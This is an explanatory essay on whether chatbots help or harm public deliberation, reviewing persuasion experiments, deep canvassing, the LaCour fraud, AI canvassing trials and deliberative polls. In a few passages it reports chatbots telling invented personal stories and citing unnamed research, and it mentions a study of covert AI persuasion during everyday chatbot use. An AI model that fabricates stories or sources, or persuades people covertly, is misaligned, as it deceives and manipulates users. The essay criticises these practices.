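# Could conversational AI improve or degrade public deliberation at scale?

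## Deliberation, persuasion and how their effects are measured

In public deliberation, people who have accurate information and disagree with one another weigh the reasons for and against a public choice. This happens in parliaments and town meetings, and less formally over dinner or in online comment threads. Unlike a vote, which only counts preferences, deliberation gives people a chance to find out whether they would keep theirs after considering the facts and their neighbours' objections.

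A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a language model (software trained on a very large body of writing to produce text) that exchanges messages with a person and adapts each reply to what the person wrote. Researchers have used chatbots to argue with people about politics, moderate discussions, ask people about their reasons, and draft statements for divided groups. Whether chatbots improve or degrade public deliberation depends on several things that are easy to confuse: how much people's views change, how long the change lasts, how many people take part, and whether anyone reasons better afterwards.

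### Changing a view and improving the reasoning behind it

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what someone thinks. It overlaps with deliberation, since people who weigh good reasons often change their minds, but either can happen without the other. For example, two neighbours might both oppose a plan to close their high street to cars. One comes to support it after a chatbot gives her three made-up statistics about air quality. The other hears the best case for each side from people the plan would affect. He still opposes it, but he now knows what the shopkeepers expect to gain or lose. A survey of attitudes would record a large effect on her and none on him, even though he is the one who deliberated.

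A measure of attitudes needs to be combined with other tests. The most basic is accurate information, which covers whether the factual claims in the conversation were true and whether participants know more at the end than at the start. Exposure to opposing reasons needs its own test, because an accurate conversation can still leave out everything that counts against its conclusion. Equal voice concerns who gets to speak and whose contributions shape the outcome. Freedom from manipulation is the hardest to measure. Roughly, an influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's judgement, for instance because its purpose is hidden or its source is faked.

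Depolarisation, the movement of opposing groups' average positions towards each other, is an ambiguous result on its own, though researchers often report it as a success. Two groups may converge because each listened to the other's reasons, or because both heard the same one-sided message.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: political equality, so that each person's voice counts the same; participation by as many people as possible; and deliberation. Institutions tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third. A mass election gives everyone one vote and lets everyone take part, but voters need not deliberate before voting. An open online forum lets large numbers of people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. The deliberative poll, for which Fishkin is known, surveys a random sample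 of the public before and after moderated small-group discussion. It gives participants equal standing and time to think, but leaves out everyone who was not selected.

Deliberation is hard to scale partly because speaking time and moderators are limited. In an hour's discussion among ten people, each gets six minutes. Giving a million people the same six minutes would require finding and paying moderators for 100,000 groups. A chatbot loosens this limit on participation because it can talk with very many people at once, but that doesn't guarantee equality. In a million private conversations with one system, citizens don't talk to each other, and whoever writes the system's instructions influences every conversation.

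### How an experiment measures an effect

In a hypothetical example, researchers want to know whether a ten-minute chat about a town's high-street plan changes support for it. They recruit 2,000 residents and have a computer randomly assign half to a chatbot that argues for the plan and half, the control group, to one that talks about gardening. Because of this random assignment, the two groups should match on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later gap in support larger than chance would produce must come from the content of the chat.

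Afterwards everyone rates the plan from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). The residents in the high-street group average 54 and the control group 50, so the persuasion effect is 4 points. To compare that with a study on a different scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the SD here is 25, the effect is 4/25 = 0.16 SD. Other studies report percentage points, which measure the change in the share of people on one side of a line, such as the line between opposing and supporting. There is no fixed conversion between percentage points and scale points, because a small shift among people near the line can move many of them across it, while a large shift among firm opponents may not move any of them across.

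A different coin toss would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures this chance variation, and here it is 25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.8 to 6.2 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, which is what "statistically significant" usually means.

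A month later the researchers survey everyone again and find a gap of 2 points. Persistence is the later effect divided by the immediate one, in this case one half. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, uses this ratio instead of the more common yes-or-no verdict on whether an effect persisted. In the invented town, the best estimate is that half the effect remained, but a hasty reader looking for a yes-or-no verdict would conclude that it had vanished, because the interval around the follow-up estimate (−0.2 to 4.2) includes zero.

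Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 residents assigned by coin toss to the high-street chat never opened it. The 4-point gap is then the effect of assignment, or of offering people the chat. If an unopened chat changes nobody's mind, the whole gap comes from the 500 who did open it, and the effect of receiving the chat is 4/0.5 = 8 points. Comparing those 500 directly with the control group would be misleading, because people who open a chat about town planning differ from people who ignore it. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, describe a way round this for door-to-door canvassing. Canvassers also knock on the control group's doors, and begin an unrelated placebo script only after identifying the voter. Researchers can then compare the people who answered the door in each group.

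### The broadcast baseline

A claim that chatbots are very persuasive needs a point of comparison. This is usually broadcast persuasion, meaning a fixed message sent to many people, such as an advertisement or a leaflet. Kalla and Broockman gathered 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. Field experiments are randomised studies in which people encounter the message in everyday life or a real campaign. Where possible, Kalla and Broockman used effects on the people the campaign actually reached.

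| Setting | Effect on vote, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

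Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they would defend is one in 175. They also ran nine experiments with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organisation. The average effect in those experiments was zero, which is a reason not to assume that a message works better merely because a person delivers it in conversation.

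Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between the settings to party labels. Shortly before a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already absorbed the arguments that matter to them, so another leaflet adds little. In ballot measures and primaries, voters don't have party labels to guide them. Deliberation is mostly about policies, so on this account the fair benchmark is closer to three points than to zero. However, 12 of the 23 estimates behind the three-point figure come from a single study of political mail. The evidence on primaries is even weaker, since the pooled interval includes zero.

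Political advertising has small effects even when researchers make sure that people watch it. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments conducted over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 49 political advertisements and 34,000 people. Each week a national sample from the polling firm YouGov saw either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The average political advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats responded about as much as Republicans.

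Estimates from single experiments in the series varied far more than that. The largest positive estimate was 0.432 scale points, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight figures without changing any conclusion. That is almost nine times the average, but the estimates varied no more than sampling chance would produce. Someone who saw only that week's result would have greatly overestimated the effect of campaign advertising, and a single striking chatbot experiment could mislead in the same way.

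In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The study enrolled 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates, and the confidence intervals rule out a change in Donald Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

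But campaigns had aimed most of the presidential advertisements at their own supporters, and asked for donations more often than they tried to persuade. Allcott and colleagues therefore measured the effects of online campaigning as the parties practised it in 2020. A campaign that spent the same money advertising to its opponents' voters might get a different result.

### How quickly the effects fade

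For a few days, advertising can have a larger effect than these averages suggest. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2006 experiment that randomised the start date and volume of television advertising in each media market during the Texas governor's race. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising for the incumbent, Rick Perry, while pollsters rang about 1,000 registered voters a day. According to a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, Perry gained 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements aired. The effect on opinion the following week was close to zero (−0.17 points).

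Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effect of a campaign advertisement fades. Its half-life was about four days in the 2000 presidential election and one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. At a constant four-day half-life, less than 1% of the effect would remain after four weeks, but in the presidential race a small part lasted at least six weeks. Hill and colleagues offer an explanation that bears on deliberation. They suggest that most people, when a pollster asks for an opinion, form one from whatever they remember, so the effect disappears when they forget the advertisement. Others judge a message as they receive it and keep that judgement after forgetting the message, but this takes more effort than most people give to a television advertisement.

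People may think harder when a conversation asks them to reply, which gives some reason to expect longer-lasting effects from canvassers and chatbots. But a lasting effect is poor evidence of good reasoning, because someone can think hard about a false claim and still believe it months later.

How long a message's effect lasts also depends on the kind of message. Coppock treats a survey answer as a weighted sum of considerations, in the simplest case Y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂. A framing message changes the weight on a consideration the person already has in mind, for example by making pollution seem more important than parking. An informative message adds a new term, w₃c₃. Coppock expected the effects of informative messages to last longer, and they did in 18 experiments with follow-up surveys. On average, about half the immediate effect remained after ten days. But ten of the 18 were repeats of experiments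 that Coppock chose partly because the originals had shown large, precise effects, so this average mostly describes messages that had an immediate effect.

People can also remember a message without being persuaded by it. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group television advertisements on immigration or transgender rights. Voters recalled the advertisements and retained a fact from one of them. But three of the four advertisements barely changed opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day.

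### From one person to a population

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: reception, in which a person encounters a message, and acceptance, in which the message changes their view. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI and note that existing research has focused almost entirely on acceptance. Survey experiments ensure reception by presenting the message to recruited participants within a questionnaire. Elsewhere, people have to choose to talk to a political chatbot over doing other things. The difference can be large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert arguments during everyday chatbot use moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for one open conversation within a survey,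 though the conversations differed in secrecy as well as setting.

A rule of thumb puts the pieces together:

population effect = share reached × effect per person reached × persistence

If one in ten residents of the invented town opens the chat, the chat moves them by 8 points on average, and half of that effect lasts until the vote, then the town's average shifts by 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. A leaflet that everybody read, with an effect of only 1 point and the same persistence, would shift it by 0.5 points. The 8 points must be the average effect on people who opened the chat, rather than on everyone assigned to it. The average for everyone assigned is already lowered by the people who never opened the chat, so multiplying it by the share reached would count them twice.

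Persistence depends on when the follow-up takes place and which question is used. Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, a persistence of roughly 0.4. On their three-question index, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, a persistence of nearly 0.6. The rule leaves out opponents' replies and whatever people pass on to their friends.

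An effect measured in a survey may not carry over fully to ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the survey effect of unskippable YouTube video ads would carry over. The median answer was about 14%, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. There was no equivalent estimate for chatbots, so in their cost calculations Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's survey effect would carry over in full, and warned that this could overstate its real effect.

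## Deep canvassing by people and by chatbots

Deep canvassing is a doorstep conversation in which a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories. Much of the evidence that it changes minds comes from Kalla and Broockman, who also found in 49 campaign experiments that contact shortly before a general election persuades almost nobody. American advocacy groups have used deep canvassing mostly on questions about stigmatised groups, such as undocumented immigrants or transgender people. It is slow and needs trained people, so several research teams have tried using a chatbot as the canvasser.

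### What happens on the doorstep

A deep canvasser spends most of the conversation asking questions, whereas a conventional canvasser delivers a short pitch and moves on. In the version that Broockman and Kalla tested in South Florida, the canvasser tells the voter that he may have to decide whether to keep a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination. She asks what he thinks of it and why, shows him a short video with arguments from both sides, and explains what "transgender" means. Then she asks about a time when other people judged him for being different.

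A voter might describe schoolmates who laughed at his accent. The canvasser asks what that felt like and whether it helps him imagine what a transgender neighbour goes through. She may also share a story of her own. Before leaving, she asks whether the conversation has changed his mind, and how.

If he says something hostile, she doesn't argue, on the theory that people defend their position when they feel attacked but may reconsider it when they feel heard. According to Hill and colleagues, the mental effort of putting his experience into words should also help any change of view last.

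A deep canvassing conversation has some of what deliberation requires, because the voter gives reasons and hears how a policy affects other people. But the canvasser is trying to win support for one side, and the voter doesn't get a similar ten-minute conversation about the other.

### The LaCour and Green study

The first famous evidence for deep canvassing was fabricated. In December 2014, *Science* published an article by Donald Green of Columbia University and Michael LaCour, a doctoral student in Los Angeles. It reported that talking with a gay canvasser for about 20 minutes made voters in Los Angeles County much warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year.

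Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. In 2015, they and the statistician Peter Aronow reported in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the survey had looked suspiciously successful from the start. More than 12% of invited voters had supposedly agreed to take part, and nearly 90% of those had answered again later. When Broockman and Kalla launched their own pilot on 6 May that year, far fewer people responded. On 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed LaCour had used, hoping to copy its procedure. The firm had no knowledge of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it was unable to do much of the recruitment the article described.

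They went back to the data that same day. The main measure was a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. LaCour claimed to have recruited two separate samples in one county, partly through participants' friends and relatives. Yet the starting scores in both samples matched those in a 2012 national survey he had access to.

Broockman and colleagues compared the two sets of scores by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which show the share of people at or below each score. The gap between LaCour's data and the national survey was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between LaCour's data and other surveys that had asked the same question was 17 to 28 points. Even the Californians in the national survey differed from LaCour's sample by 6 points.

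The later scores looked like the starting scores with random noise added:

later score = starting score + ε, where ε is normally distributed with an SD of about 8.4

Broockman and colleagues applied this formula to the national survey, rounded the results and kept them between 0 and 100. They could not statistically distinguish the simulated scores from those LaCour had posted for one of his follow-ups. Real answers to a thermometer question bunch at 50, as LaCour's starting scores did, but in the follow-ups the added noise had spread those scores out. The voters whom canvassers had supposedly reached also had the same starting attitudes as the voters they had missed, although in real experiments people who answer the door usually differ from people who don't.

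Broockman and colleagues wrote that none of these patterns was proof by itself, but that one simple procedure could produce all of them. Green asked *Science* to retract the article on 19 May, and the journal did so nine days later. In the notice, *Editorial retraction*, the journal's editor, McNutt (2015), wrote that LaCour had misrepresented payments to participants and made a false statement about sponsorship. LaCour also admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist, as Bartlett (2015) reported in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*. He did not agree to the retraction (Retraction Watch, *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections*, 2015). The day after the retraction, he posted a rebuttal, which Discover magazine criticised in *The problem with Michael LaCour's rebuttal*.

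Green had worked from the files LaCour gave him and never checked the original survey responses, which he called "a serious mistake". In Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Broockman credits open data with exposing the fraud, since nobody could have run these tests if LaCour had not posted a dataset.

### The South Florida trial

A year after the retraction, *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, *Science*, 2016) reported a real trial with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. Half the voters had the conversation about transgender people, while a placebo group talked about recycling.

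The conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. According to Broockman and Kalla, this was more than Americans' average gain in warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted throughout the three-month follow-up. Support for the anti-discrimination law also rose, and some of that increase remained after voters saw counterarguments. The effect LaCour fabricated for voters reached in his second study was smaller, at 6.8 points.

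In South Florida, canvassers who were not transgender did as well as those who were. This leaves open the possibility that a chatbot, which belongs to no group, could also canvass effectively. LaCour and Green, by contrast, had attributed their supposed result to contact with a gay person telling their own story.

Ten points is a very large effect compared with that of any campaign advertisement, and observers asked how far it would generalise. A commentary on the political science blog The Monkey Cage accepted the result but suggested that the canvassers might have reached people who were about to shift anyway, because attitudes towards transgender people were new and changing fast. Views on abortion, which had barely moved in the United States in decades, could be much harder to change. The commentary also doubted that a campaign could do for many thousands of voters what the trial had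 done for a few hundred. If one organisation succeeded, its opponents could send out canvassers too, which would reduce the benefit. Broockman and Kalla had expressed a similar reservation about entrenched attitudes, according to *A Chat on the Porch Reduces Transphobia* in Pacific Standard.

### Stories and arguments

In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three larger field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. In the experiment on immigration, some voters heard arguments for more inclusive policies, and their attitudes did not detectably change. Others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. Their attitudes towards undocumented immigrants improved, and the improvement lasted at least four months.

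The improvement was small, about 0.08 SD. In the two experiments on transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, those effects amount to one or two points. South Florida's 10 points would be about a third of an SD, even if answers on the feeling thermometer varied widely. Chance may explain part of the drop between South Florida and the later experiments, because small trials with striking results tend to overestimate the true effect. A change of topic can't fully explain it, since two of the three later experiments were also about transgender people. A new campaign would probably have an effect closer to the 2020 figures.

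In later field and survey experiments, Kalla and Broockman tested which kind of story makes deep canvassing effective. Their results favour what they call perspective-getting, which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the group. This differs from recalling a loosely similar experience of one's own, the central step in the South Florida script. Perspective-getting also gives the voter information about what happened to somebody, much as the neighbour in the high-street example learned what shopkeepers stood to lose. But one story is weak evidence about a policy, especially since the canvasser chose it.

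Kalla told Retraction Watch in 2025 that he and Broockman had run "at least nine or 10 replications" on various issues. Brock-Petroshius's dissertation, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, describes an independent test from a campaign to reduce the number of people in jail. A community organisation held more than 1,400 deep canvassing conversations with registered voters in majority-white neighbourhoods of Los Angeles County. Half the conversations dealt openly with racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and half did not mention race.

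Brock-Petroshius and Gilens report in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) that both versions raised support for reducing the jail population one week later. The frank discussion of racism did not provoke the backlash that earlier research suggested it would. But most of the effect disappeared once voters heard an opposing message, and the effect also had limited durability at six months. This result is more discouraging than South Florida's, and it may be more informative about deliberation, because people in a real dispute hear from both sides and a view that lasts only until the first counterargument contributes little to a public decision.

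### Two chatbots in the canvasser's place

Deep canvassers reach few people, averaging about nine voters each in South Florida and about 30 in the 2020 experiments. In a working paper, *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested a chatbot as a possible way around this limit. The chatbot held deep canvassing conversations about undocumented immigrants, asking participants about their own experience and telling them stories of immigrants' lives. The control group had conversations with the same structure about which smartphones they liked.

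Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, to talk with people about transgender rights. Its instructions were to proceed much as a canvasser would: make contact, find out what the participant values, express respect for those values, look for common ground, and end by suggesting some action. They also told it to avoid argument and write at a ninth-grade reading level.

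Crabtree and colleagues added moral matching, which the South Florida script did not include. Before the chat, each participant filled in a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot then had to argue in terms of the concern that mattered most to that person. Someone who scored high on authority, for instance, might hear about medical associations' guidelines.

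| | Costello and colleagues | Crabtree and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Undocumented immigrants | Transgender rights |
| People randomised | 1,108 | 2,877 |
| Chatbot's approach | Questions about experience, stories about immigrants | Arguments fitted to the person's moral values |
| Control group | Matching chat about smartphones | No conversation |
| Effect at once | 0.12 SD less prejudice, 0.14 SD more support for pro-immigration policies | 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure and the statistical model |
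| Follow-up | Five weeks: 2.56 points less prejudice out of 100 | One week: 1.7 points warmer out of 100 (95% interval −0.7 to 4.7) |

The immediate effects in the two studies are more similar in size than they appear. Crabtree and colleagues found that the chat raised warmth towards transgender people by about 4 points, after adjusting for uneven dropout and people's starting views. Their standard errors imply that thermometer scores had an SD of about 31 points, so the effect was roughly 0.13 SD, almost the same as the reduction in prejudice that Costello and colleagues found. The larger figures in the Crabtree range come mainly from questions about intended actions, such as signing a petition, and from an index that included those questions.

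These effects are a little larger than the 0.04 to 0.08 SD that human canvassers achieved in 2020, but this does not show that chatbots are better canvassers. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers turned up unannounced at people's homes, and the effects were still measurable months later. The chatbots talked to people who had agreed to take part in a survey, and the first measurement came minutes after the chat. Neither chatbot trial included a human canvasser, and Crabtree and colleagues decline to make the comparison.

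### People who left the conversation

Uneven dropout may have biased the Crabtree estimates. Of the people assigned to the chatbot, 12.2% dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group, who went straight to the questions. Some people probably got bored during the six rounds of messages. But others may have left because they didn't want a machine to lecture them about transgender rights. If so, the remaining chatbot group was friendlier to transgender people before the chatbot had persuaded anyone.

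Crabtree and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They adjusted for the attitudes and characteristics that participants had reported beforehand, and the immediate effects remained. They also calculated worst-case limits, called Lee bounds. In the chatbot group, 87.8% of participants finished, compared with 98.5% in the control group, so about 11% of the control group's finishers have no counterpart in the chatbot group. The most pessimistic estimate comes from assuming that these were the control group's most hostile people, removing them, and comparing the averages again.

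On that assumption, the effect on intended actions was still slightly positive, at 0.07, but the effect on warmth became −2 points, and the other two measures also fell below zero. Crabtree and colleagues rightly regard this scenario as extreme, because it requires everyone who left to have been more hostile than everyone who stayed. But hostile people are the most likely to abandon such a conversation, so dropout probably caused some of the bias that the bounds guard against. The true effects are probably closer to the adjusted estimates than to the bounds, because the researchers knew how warmly everyone had felt towards transgender people before the chat.

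A third automated trial, *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested a simpler program that contacted people through social media. The program detected the topic of each reply and chose a suitable message from a set the researchers had written in advance, based on scripts by transgender people's allies from the original doorstep study. After adjusting for who dropped out, the researchers found that attitudes towards transgender people had improved, but the worst-case bounds on the effect again included zero.

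Costello and colleagues gave their control group a smartphone chat, which is a better design for this purpose. Both groups had a similar amount of typing to do, so tedium should have driven out about as many people from each, though some might still have left because of the subject. The control chat also removes any effect of having a pleasant conversation with an attentive chatbot, an effect that remains in the Crabtree estimate.

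### Did one effect really last longer?

Costello and colleagues still found less prejudice after five weeks, while Crabtree and colleagues could not confirm any lasting change after one week. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the results differ, so it is too early to look for what the first chatbot did better.

The p-value that Costello and colleagues report (0.005) implies a standard error of about 0.9 points and an interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.3 points. The Crabtree interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. The gap between the two estimates is 2.56 − 1.71 = 0.85 points, with a standard error of √(0.9² + 1.4²), or about 1.7. If the two effects were equal, chance would routinely produce a gap this size, which is half its standard error. The comparison is rough, because one study measured prejudice and the other warmth, but it shows that the "lasting" and "fading" results differ little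 here.

The Crabtree follow-up was imprecise mainly because so many people were missing from it. More than half of each group did not return, which left 1,155 of the original 2,877. And the measures did not all fade together:

| Measure in the Crabtree trial | At once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements supporting transgender rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Warmth (points out of 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |
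| Intended actions | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD |

The effect on agreement did not decline, though with the smaller sample it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on intentions fell by about four fifths, the only drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The chatbot was instructed to close by suggesting action, and minutes later people answered a survey question about how likely they were to act. Some were probably still agreeing with the suggestion, which would inflate the immediate effect without changing anyone's beliefs.

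If a difference in persistence exists, the data rule out few explanations for it. Elapsed time cannot explain it, because the effect that seemed to last had five times as long to fade. The 2024 US election is not a good explanation by itself either, because both studies took place around it. Changes might last longer on immigration, and Chen and colleagues' chatbot, which also argued for immigrants, kept about half its effect for five weeks. But human canvassers have also produced lasting changes on transgender issues. Crabtree and colleagues wonder whether non-human persuaders have trouble prompting the deeper thought required for lasting change. Costello and colleagues' result is evidence against that as a general rule.

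The difference in prompts is the most interesting possibility, but neither trial can test it. Costello and colleagues used a language model to code their transcripts and find which exchanges were associated with larger changes. The strongest predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked whether the participant had any experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the chatbot told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change.

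This finding is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to the immigration chat, but the participants' own replies determined whether the sequence took place. People who admit to having no experience may be more cooperative, or may hold weaker opinions than people who have worked alongside immigrants for years, and weaker opinions are easier to change. The human experiment from 2020 is better evidence for the story explanation because Kalla and Broockman assigned the stories at random. A direct test would randomly tell some chatbots to use stories and others to use only facts. It would also help settle a dispute with researchers who think chatbots persuade through information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation.

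Crabtree and colleagues did not randomise the degree of moral matching either, and they had no chatbot that made generic arguments, so they can't tell whether the matching itself persuaded anyone. In practice, GPT-4o appealed to fairness above everything else in about nine out of ten chats, whoever it was talking to. Its two main themes matched both of the participant's top concerns in 36% of chats and neither in 16%. Participants with a full match ended up about 4.8 points warmer than those with none, after adjusting for their starting views, but that advantage had gone a week later.

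### Invented stories and real reach

A canvasser who tells a voter about her brother's deportation is vouching for something that happened, whereas any personal story a chatbot tells is second-hand or made up. In describing their prompt, Crabtree and colleagues list personal stories among its methods, with the word "simulated" in brackets. In one of their sample exchanges, the chatbot describes a mother who grew closer to her transgender son but doesn't say who she is. In another, it says research from Harvard and Johns Hopkins shows that protections for transgender people improve social cohesion, but it names no study.

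Both examples would do badly on the tests of accuracy and freedom from manipulation, even if the participant came away more tolerant. These trials measured attitudes and intentions, so they can't show whether anyone understood the issue better. The invented stories are avoidable. Offer-Westort and colleagues' program chose from messages that people had written and could check, including other people's experiences told in the third person. A language model could draw on a similar collection of true stories, though it might lose some flexibility.

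The clearest advantage of chatbots is their cost. Crabtree and colleagues put the price at about $0.15 per conversation, or $150,000 for a million, but this covers only the use of the model. An organisation would still have to get a million people to start the conversation and finish it. One in eight participants in the Crabtree trial left early, even though they had signed up for a survey. If 5% of a city's residents completed such a conversation, and each became 2.56 points less prejudiced for five weeks, the city's average prejudice would fall by about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale (0.05 × 2.56) during that time.

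## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Unlike deep canvassers, who hope to win support for one side, the organisers of a deliberative poll are supposed to have no preferred answer. Between the opening and closing surveys, participants read the arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them with people who disagree, and question experts. This usually takes a weekend, so they have far more time to reason than a voter has with a canvasser on a doorstep.

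*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that Fishkin's centre at Stanford organised more than 50 such polls in person between 1990 and 2017. The centre has since held many online, with software in place of the moderator. America in One Room, held in person in 2019, shows how the original method works.

### A weekend in Dallas

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a panel that represents the American population, and another 844 as a control group that only answered questionnaires. Before seeing any material, everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

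Participants received a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with differing politics had checked the briefing for balance. The participants met in a Dallas hotel from Thursday to Sunday, in groups of about 13 that stayed together throughout. Each group discussed a topic for 90 minutes and agreed on questions, which it then put to a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Groups could also send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers.

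Several of these arrangements guard against the risk that discussion will make like-minded groups more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this tends to happen because members hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to fit in. In Dallas the organisers assigned people to groups at random, so most heard both sides. The moderators never gave their own opinions or asked for a show of hands, and participants recorded their final views in a confidential questionnaire, which all but three of the 526 completed.

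### What changed by Sunday

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. At least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale on each one. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 proposals, and the change was statistically significant on 20 compared with the control group, whose views barely moved.

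| Proposal (average support, 0 to 10) | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
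| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The two parties in this table moved towards each other only on Central American aid. On refugees, the minimum wage and trade, both moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one moved further. The researchers still define this as depolarisation, but it looks more like a group finding some arguments stronger than others than like two sides compromising. On average, participants moved left in four of the five policy areas and right on the economy.

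People who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so some of them would appear to moderate even without discussion. Comparison with the control group accounts for this, and the convergence among the most extreme partisans remained significant on all 26 proposals. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply. Depolarisation therefore seems to depend on how far apart people start.

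Democrats also became 13 points warmer towards Republicans on the 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, and Republicans became 14 points warmer towards Democrats. The 2016 doorstep trial in South Florida had raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points in ten minutes, so the weekend in a hotel produced only slightly larger gains and took much longer. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for the public, highlights a rise from 5 to 29 among the Republicans with the most strongly held policy views, a group of only ten people.

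### A year later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. It averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the weekend, participants had moved most of the way back to their old positions, and the remaining change could no longer be distinguished from the control group's. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

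In October 2020, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the real result, while the participants favoured Biden by 28.2 points. About 91% of the participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group.

It is odd that policy views returned to normal while votes did not. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening" caused by the weekend. Participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely, to agree that their political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The difference in knowledge appeared only in the months after they left Dallas, which suggests that they had begun to seek out political news on their own. The changes were largest among people with moderate policy views, who had started out less engaged than those on either side.

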